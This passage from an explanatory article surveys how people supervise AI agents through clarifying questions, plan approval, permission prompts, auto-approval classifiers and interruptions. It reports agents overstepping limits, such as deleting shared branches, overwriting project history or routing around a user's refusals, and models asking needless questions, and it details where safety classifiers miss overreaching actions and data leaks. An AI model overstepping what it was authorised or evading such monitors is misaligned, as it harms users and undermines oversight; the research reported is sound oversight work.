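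Asking about the goal right after the analyst sends the request mostly suits both the analyst and the agent. The analyst is still thinking about the report and probably hasn't started anything else, and the agent has done almost no work that the answer could undo. If a question comes up later, such as which of two tables to trust, the agent could hold it until the analyst reaches a break and meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on the answer. But most agents can't tell when the analyst reaches a break.

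### Using the wait

On shorter runs, the person may be at the screen with nothing to do. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* tested a side panel called Sidecar for these waits, which lasted a median of about 75 seconds in the study. Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made that the request left open, along with ideas the user might want to explore. For a tool that plans shared meals, it might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. The agent keeps working instead of stopping to ask a question, and the user can ignore the list.

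Sixteen people built small web tools or made video clips, once with Sidecar and once without. They spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. With Sidecar, six of them noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, when they could stop the agent or prepare a correction. Participants also felt their attention was less fragmented, but their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

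The panel's usefulness also depends on which decisions it shows. One designer saw details of an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, when she would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and font. The participants all worked for one large technology company and used Sidecar for a single session, and five said its novelty affected how much they used it. The study measured attention and experience rather than the quality of the finished work. A panel like this also helps only while the user is nearby, which is unlikely for most of a run that lasts hours.

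### Giving a question credit for what follows

One reason that models ask so little is that common training methods score each reply by itself. A question finishes nothing, so a confident guess tends to score higher even if the user has to correct it later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, gave questions credit for what happens afterwards. For each possible reply $m$, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

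$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{simulated future turns})\big]$$

$$R = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement score}$$

The task score measures the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. An AI judge assigns the engagement score.

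In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides the function immediately, but the function also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors. Both replies get no reward if they are judged on task success alone, because the first function is wrong and the second reply contains no code. After two simulated turns, the question has led to a correct function and gets the higher reward.

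Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The best-known version of their training raised success on coding tasks from 11% to 13% and on maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, compared with the same model prompted to ask questions. The 18.5% improvement in the paper's abstract is an average of relative gains, so it sounds larger than these changes of a few percentage points.

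The study also tested the model with real people, which is rare in this field. Each of 201 participants wrote a document with one of three anonymous assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and spent 10.4% less time. Those who used a model that was only prompted to ask questions took longer than either group, and one complained that it repeated the same questions "over and over".

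Training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from 10%. The length penalty discourages every extra word, whether the question is useful or pointless.

### Scoring the question itself

Simulating what follows becomes expensive when it includes a long agent run. An alternative is to reward a question for how much its answer reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, did this for customer-service tasks in a simulated shop and airline. A small separate model, the clarifier, looks at the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward is

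$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

where $G$ is a written description of the user's true goal, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is everything so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and answer. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable to the model, and exactly 0 if the clarifier stays silent.

Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to the analyst wanting revenue, and the answer raises this to 95%. Ignoring the division by length, the reward for asking is $\log(0.95/0.40) \approx 0.87$. If the probability was already 95% and an irrelevant exchange lowered it to 90%, the reward would be about −0.05, so not asking would be better.

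Deng and colleagues used a strict simulated user that gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions. A very helpful one would undermine this reward by revealing the whole goal when asked, "Can you tell me more?"

With one agent, the untrained clarifier intervened 4.2 times per task and slightly lowered success. After training, it intervened 1.3 times per task and raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%. Rewarding questions that an AI judge considered good produced a success rate of 13.2%, lower than asking nothing. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, while intervening 1.2 times and adding only 0.3 steps per task.

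These are modest gains on 165 test tasks. The first agent completed only 18% of tasks even when it had the user's full goal, so missing information wasn't its main obstacle. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions in a separate test, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell, perhaps because irrelevant exchanges distracted the agent.

### Rewarding questions a user can answer

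An informative question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to question people who report software bugs. They considered rewarding it whenever the agent fixed the bug, but each training example would have required a full agent run of up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't have shown which question helped. They scored the questions on four properties instead:

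1. *Non-redundancy*: the bug report doesn't already contain the answer.
2. *Diversity*: the questions don't repeat one another or follow a template that would fit any bug.
3. *Answerability*: the complete report contains the answer, which stands in for what the user knows.
4. *Task relevance*: the question seeks the kind of information most closely linked to success.

The weights for the fourth property come from an experiment that removed different kinds of information from bug reports and compared an agent's success on 700 of them. Error messages and similar details mattered most. Each property supplies a quarter of the reward, and a set of questions that fails one check gets nothing for the later ones. Without this order, the model could earn a high answerability score by asking for facts already in the report.

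| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, came within three bugs of GPT-5's success on a set of 250 while asking 41% fewer questions. For one bug, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

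Why the method works is less clear. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the answerability reward, success fell to 24.4%, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, so unanswerable questions are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Even with the reward, well over half of CLARITI's questions had no useful answer in the complete report, and a real user might find just three questions tiresome. CLARITI also asks all its questions before the work begins, so it can't follow up on anything the agent discovers later.

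### Discouraging needless questions

None of these rewards directly punishes a model for questioning a request that was already clear. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, added such a penalty. Their training data labels each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

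A second reward measures how much the user's reply helps predict the right answer. It resembles the reward in Deng and colleagues' study, but a frozen copy of the model does the scoring, so the standard doesn't shift as the trained model changes.

After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions about financial tables and 26% of clear ones. Before that, it had learned from example conversations and never asked. But only about 16% of the questions in this benchmark are ambiguous. If the test questions follow that proportion, roughly three in five of the model's requests for clarification were unnecessary. Even a low rate of needless questions can annoy users if most of their requests are clear.

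Training a model to ask questions in one kind of task can also make it ask needless ones in another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on customer-service and assistant tasks, some of which required it to ask for missing details. The model then started asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers added two automatic graders, one that penalised unnecessary content such as follow-up questions and one that penalised clarifying instead of answering. They weighted each grader's penalty by how often human labels agreed with its flags. The penalties reduced the unwanted questions, but a grader that penalises clarification in general could also discourage useful questions.

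Rewards based on information gain also don't depend on when the agent asks. A question at step 15 earns the same reward as one at step 2 if the answer reveals the same amount, even though the agent may by then have done most of the work based on a wrong guess. CollabLLM's reward could in principle reflect this because it depends on the final result, but the method simulates only a few turns ahead. A reward for long runs would also have to subtract the work that an earlier question would have saved.

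## Approving plans and approving actions

Besides answering an agent's questions, a person can supervise it by approving its plan or its individual actions. Approving the plan mainly helps the person catch a misunderstanding of the task early, while approving actions mainly helps prevent damage.

### Agreeing on a plan before the run

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research in which the user and the agent write the plan together, a process called co-planning. The lead agent first decides whether the request is clear, and asks a question if it isn't. It then lists the steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the sub-agent that will do the work. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the agent write a new plan. No steps run until the user accepts the plan, and the agent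 has to get approval again if it later needs a different one.

The steps are in plain language. A plan written as a computer program could express more, but fewer users would understand it.

Reviewing a plan can also prompt users to share knowledge the agent would never have asked about. In one example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear, so the agent has no reason to ask a question. But a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can correct the plan in seconds.

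Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a similar system, Cocoa, into a document editor for researchers. They first interviewed nine PhD students, who wanted help searching the literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. Cocoa therefore lets the user assign each step to the agent or to themselves. The agent can run one step at a time, or continue until it reaches a step assigned to the user.

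The user can also correct a step's output, change the later steps and run them again. If the later steps no longer make sense after an edit, Cocoa proposes new ones. In the customer report, the agent could rank the customers, the analyst could remove the closed accounts, and the agent could then write the text.

Sixteen researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chatbot built on the same model, and about as easy to use. The chatbot had no editable plan, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from having a plan or from being able to change it partway through.

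Commercial products have simpler versions. Google's Deep Research writes a new plan if the user comments on the first one, and GitHub's Copilot Workspace let users edit the plan directly. Coding agents such as Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes its approach before changing any files.

### What happened when people edited plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people, who supervised an agent in a simulated environment on six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, exchanging currency and planning a trip. Three of the agent's six plans had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Within each half, some could approve or correct every action, while the others let the agent run by itself.

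| | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plans | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results, all tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing improved the plan for exchanging currency but made all three correct plans worse on average. Checking actions helped most with the trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The differences in overall success were small enough to be due to chance.

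Even when the plan had the top quality rating, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it got a detail of an action wrong or couldn't produce a valid action.

Editing also did not make people better at judging which plans to trust. Among participants who could read the plans but not change them, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. People who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and were less confident in the plans.

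The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Current models write better plans and carry them out more reliably, so these success rates are a poor guide to how today's products perform. But the damage from editing could matter more now, because more of the plans people edit will already be correct. Some of that damage may come from an unusual rule in the study that allowed only one action per main step.

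### Why a wrong plan wins approval

That rule explains the failure on the currency task. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The system turned each step into one action, so the agent never made the second transaction. The plan looked complete, and only someone who remembered the rule from the tutorial would have known to split the step.

He and colleagues think people trusted such plans because the plans were plausible. They were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

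The same comparison would not help the analyst. The plan "Take last quarter's sales from the billing table, rank the customers and chart the top ten" matches the request well. Only someone who knows that the billing table includes unpaid bills would see the mistake.

He and colleagues suggest showing, beside each step, the action the agent expects to take, or having the agent do a trial run so people can check the plan together with its results. For the customer report, an early list of the top ten names would serve this purpose.

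### Checking again partway through

Later work has looked at adding checkpoints during the run. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to confirm the result. When something had gone wrong, participants usually read the agent's record from the beginning until they found the first error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it.

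This pattern makes early errors slow to fix. Suppose a run has 30 steps of one minute each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 5. If a person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 26 steps. With a check every ten steps, the person finds the mistake after step 10 and the agent redoes only six. This saves 20 minutes of rework but adds two checks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues built a model of this trade-off that places checkpoints where they minimise the expected total time.

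They then tested the model's checkpoints with 48 people. Tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. The saving was smaller than in the example because errors don't always come early and every check takes time. The example also assumes the person notices the mistake at the first check, which is doubtful given how many people trusted flawed plans. And approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it, which agents don't always do.

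### How a permission prompt works

A permission prompt pauses a single action for approval. When the model makes a tool call to run a command or send a message, the harness shows the request to the person and waits for an answer before carrying it out. The person can usually allow it once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. If they refuse, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and normally tries another way to finish the task.

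Products differ in which actions need a user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default requires approval before it runs commands or changes files. Magentic-UI is more selective, and its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate model checks whether each click needs approval.

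Whether an action can be undone is a better guide to when an agent should ask for approval than the number of steps. An agent could run 200 read-only queries for the customer report without changing the company's data, but nobody can take back an email to the whole sales team. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a checkbox or one argument in a command can have far larger consequences than its size suggests.

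The risk of an action depends on its circumstances as well as its type. Deleting a file, for example, is much less serious if there is a backup. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about permission decisions. In the survey, 69.2% were less willing to allow deletions than other actions, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. They recommend that permission prompts show whether the person can undo an action, and how.

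Read-only access can also cause harm. An agent can read a password without changing anything on the computer, but if the password leaks, nobody can undo the leak. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for permission. Anthropic gives it as the reason for building auto mode, and reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve most of them, and the 93% figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading.

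People's reports of their own habits are better evidence. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well underreport this. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Some people turn to auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission each time, and experienced users do this more often.

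People who check the finished work carefully don't necessarily check the actions that produced it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands, reading secret files and using the internet. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these kinds of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

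This is a problem because the two checks catch different things. A command that deletes a database or sends a password to another server may leave no trace in the code that the developer reviews afterwards. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines the agent changed, were the exception, in that they approved four of the riskier kinds of action without close review less often than others did.

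Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to fully explain it. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the agents' requests for approval less closely.

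### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a model that decides whether an action should go ahead. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

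The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files.

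The aim is to judge what the user authorised, which may be less than what would help finish the task. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The classifier is supposed to block the deletion because the request is vague and the action is hard to undo.

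Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions it blocks | Overreaching actions it misses | Data leaks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than turning prompts off, but arguably worse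 than carefully approving each action by hand.

Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the feature's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the new classifier reviews only a small share of actions.

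Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, which helps with a command like "run this script", whose safety depends on the script. Gomes and McPeak describe testing it on 6,122 labelled examples from normal work as well as artificial dangerous cases, but they don't say how many dangerous actions it missed. Its low interruption rate therefore shows that it is convenient but not how safe it is.

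### Two hundred prompts or ten

Whether a filter makes a person's approval more useful depends on how much more carefully they read when there are fewer prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers except for the 17%, that:

- a run includes 200 actions that would each trigger a prompt, and the person would refuse four of them if they understood what they did;
- a person who reads carelessly spends 3 seconds on each prompt and refuses 25% of the unwanted actions;
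- a person who reads carefully spends 30 seconds and refuses 90%;
- a filter misses 17% of the unwanted actions and sends ten actions in total to the person.

| | Time spent | Unwanted actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, careless reading | 10 minutes | 3.0 |
| 10 filtered prompts, careful reading | 5 minutes | 1.0 |
| 200 prompts, careful reading | 100 minutes | 0.4 |

The filter lets through an average of 0.7 unwanted actions without showing them to the person. The person sees the other 3.3 and wrongly approves 0.3 of them. This is much safer than reading all the prompts carelessly, and it takes half the time. Reading all 200 carefully would be safer still, but few people would spend 100 minutes on it.

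More generally, if the filter misses a share $m$ of unwanted actions, a careful reader refuses a share $c$ and a careless one a share $r$, the filter helps when

$$(1 - m)\,c > r$$

If the person reads no more carefully than before, $c$ equals $r$ and the filter makes things worse, because it can only hide unwanted actions from them.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason for concern about this. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

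One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, a model first let eight harmless actions through, leaving ten to review, including all seven unrequested actions. The group with fewer prompts was no stricter, refusing 54% of the unrequested actions compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything.

If careful readers in the example refused only 54%, about 2.2 unwanted actions would go ahead instead of 1.0. The filter would still work better than careless reading, but by much less. Eighteen prompts in a couple of minutes probably don't cause much fatigue, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond after 200. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which seems useful even though nobody had requested it.

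When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to get around the block, whereas the filter in the example sends each blocked action to the person. Auto mode stops and involves the person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. With the example's numbers, refusing all ten flagged actions would let through only 0.7 unwanted ones, but it would also block about seven harmless ones. That would be a higher rate of false alarms than Anthropic reports.

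### Rules that people write and rules that software learns

People could also avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance. A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions.

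Overall, the rule-writing group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that approved every action individually. The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people are better protected just by writing their own rules.

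In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead built a coding agent that learns when to ask. Hard limits, such as never writing to the live system's configuration files, apply whatever the model decides. For other actions, a small statistical model estimates how much supervision each one needs, using 13 features that include the size of the change, its possible effects and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead and lists the action in a summary, or stops and asks.

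Shukla and colleagues tested it on 11 changes to a small program, using made-up histories of a cautious and a permissive developer. They used another model to judge which changes needed a check.

| | Hedwig | Claude Code with written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: necessary checks made | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cautious: unnecessary checks | 2 | 0 |
| Permissive: unnecessary checks | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig caught more of what the cautious developer would have wanted to see but asked the permissive one four needless questions. The test involved no real developers and only 11 changes, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not whether it would suit people over months of use.

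Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve the same request repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry. A system that learns from approvals and treats them as a sign of trust will then ask even less often, when the person has already stopped paying attention. Hedwig also considers how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may help, and its hard limits don't loosen with repeated approvals.

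A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the original refusal. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the analyst refuses to let the agent email the report to the sales team, they may object only to sending an attachment, or they may not want the sales team to see the report at all. If the agent then puts the report in the team's shared folder, it goes against the refusal only in the second case.

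## Watching, questioning and interrupting an agent while it works

A person who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent work and step in when it makes a mistake, as long as they are looking at the right moment and recognise it.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the most detailed figures on how often people step in. It uses Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and 998,481 separate tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Claude classified most of this material because privacy rules barred the researchers from reading it.

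The study measures Claude's work in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January. This increase was gradual instead of jumping with each new model, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed as well as better models.

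People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

Both comparisons cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may already have worked differently from other users when they started.

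In the API data, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

### Who stops the run, and why

Claude also stops by itself to consult the user. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic lists the most common reasons on each side:

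| Why Claude stopped | Why people interrupted Claude |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches (35%) | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked (32%) |
| To get test results or other clues to a problem (21%) | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To get missing passwords or access (12%) | They wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) |
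| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, so the total consists mostly of stops made for other reasons. The order is reversed in the SWE-chat sessions, where clarifications are counted separately and users interrupted more often than the agent asked for clarification.

People interrupt for equally mixed reasons. At least 14% of interruptions didn't correct anything, because the person had what they needed or wanted to take over. People can also notice that an agent is stuck without reading any of its work.

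These counts don't show whether either side stopped at the right moment. An interruption 20 steps after a mistake counts the same as one made immediately. Anthropic warns that Claude may pause at the wrong time or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops.

### Closer watching, or more to correct

Anthropic thinks the rise in interruptions reflects a change in how people supervise, which would mean that people who turn off approvals are still supervising. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary.

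But a footnote in the study offers another explanation, that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The interruption rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 6% of turns and the user interrupts 5%, while an experienced user's agent goes wrong in 18% and the user interrupts 9%. Even if every interruption catches a mistake, the new user catches 83% of mistakes and the experienced user catches only 50%, despite interrupting more often.

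Longer turns could also produce the increase. Someone who interrupts on average once per 20 minutes of agent work will interrupt about 5% of one-minute turns and nearly 10% of two-minute turns, even if they watch both equally closely. The study doesn't report turn lengths by experience, so it can't rule this out.

Interviews suggest that people often wait until they see a problem before acting. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Some monitored agents in real time, but developers generally aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight and used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee of correct code.

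Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One paid little attention to what the agent was doing "unless it is not working", and another watched YouTube while Codex ran. In a later experiment, 36 participants readily found faults when a check visibly failed but often missed silent faults while feeling confident. If this is typical, many interruptions are reactions to obvious trouble, and the 9% figure is weak evidence of how many hidden mistakes people catch.

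Anthropic's later reports don't update the interruption rates. One of them, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 12 actions when the user was an expert in the task's subject, and five when the user was a novice.

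When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Knowing the subject probably helps people steer an agent out of trouble. But Claude rated each person's expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them, so the rating already includes some of the skill it is supposed to explain.

Manual approval was still Claude Code's default at the time of the February study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. One reason was approval fatigue. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%.

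A classifier that flags dangerous actions won't detect that the agent misunderstood an analyst who meant revenue. With fewer prompts drawing attention to the run, catching that kind of mistake depends more on whether the analyst chooses to look.

### Why people take over from a web agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded how people intervened while a web agent worked. Twenty participants each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. They could pause the agent at any time, do some steps themselves and hand control back. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the participants' own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9.

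Participants stepped in for three main reasons:

- *Errors.* The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or repeated the same useless action.
- *Preferences.* The agent ignored a stated requirement, such as a price limit, or made a choice the request had left open. Some participants asked for toothpaste and thought to name a brand only after seeing what the agent was doing.
- *Difficult websites.* The agent couldn't handle a menu or a test for human visitors. Some people also took over before a step they feared the agent would get wrong.

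People who discover a preference this way, while watching, may need only a click to correct the agent.

Guo and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, how much they did themselves, and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. "Hands-on" users often swapped control with the agent. "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier, made a short correction and handed the task back. The researchers chose the number of groups, and the boundaries between groups are uncertain because the study had only 20 participants.

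They then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. An agent with such a model could pause only when the user was likely to want to intervene. The table gives the share of steps predicted correctly and the F1 score for interventions, which combines precision and recall as the *HiL-Bench* score does.

| Predictor | Steps judged correctly | F1 for interventions |
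|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 0.231 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |

The paper's summary reports that accuracy improved by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the same models before training. Gemma's gain looks large mainly because the untrained model predicted far too many interventions. After training, it was only as accurate as never predicting an intervention. Its F1 score was slightly higher than that of always predicting one, but this small lead is uncertain because the test set had only about 37 steps with an intervention.

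Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a working browser agent. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier version. Only four people used both versions, and participants were not randomly assigned, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

Even a perfect predictor of this kind would only predict when people do step in, which may differ from when they should. If the analyst never notices unpaid bills in the billing table, a model trained on the analyst's past interventions won't learn from them to pause there.

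### Seeing the problem in time

The way a person supervises an agent can prevent problems, help the person correct them, or both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tried to separate these effects. Their 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they delegated work and how closely they involved the person.

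The supervision strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than whether they could correct them. When supervision centred on a plan, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. No strategy scored best on every participant rating.

For instance, a plan that says to save the customer report as a draft makes the agent less likely to email it. But if the agent opens the email form and fills in the sales team's address anyway, the analyst still has to notice before it presses "send". Participants' comments also suggested that whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment.

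Stopping an agent is also easier than correcting it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web agents on sites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent. They often avoided them by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which left the work undone. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

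A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that people can intervene meaningfully only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small deviations become serious failures. Many users aren't watching at that point. *Sidekick* (2026) found that people either watch a computer-use agent in the foreground or leave it in the background while they do something else. Its system showed returning users a summary that included more than text, which reduced errors more than the comparison systems did. Such a summary can help users catch up, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

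### Asking an agent for its reasons

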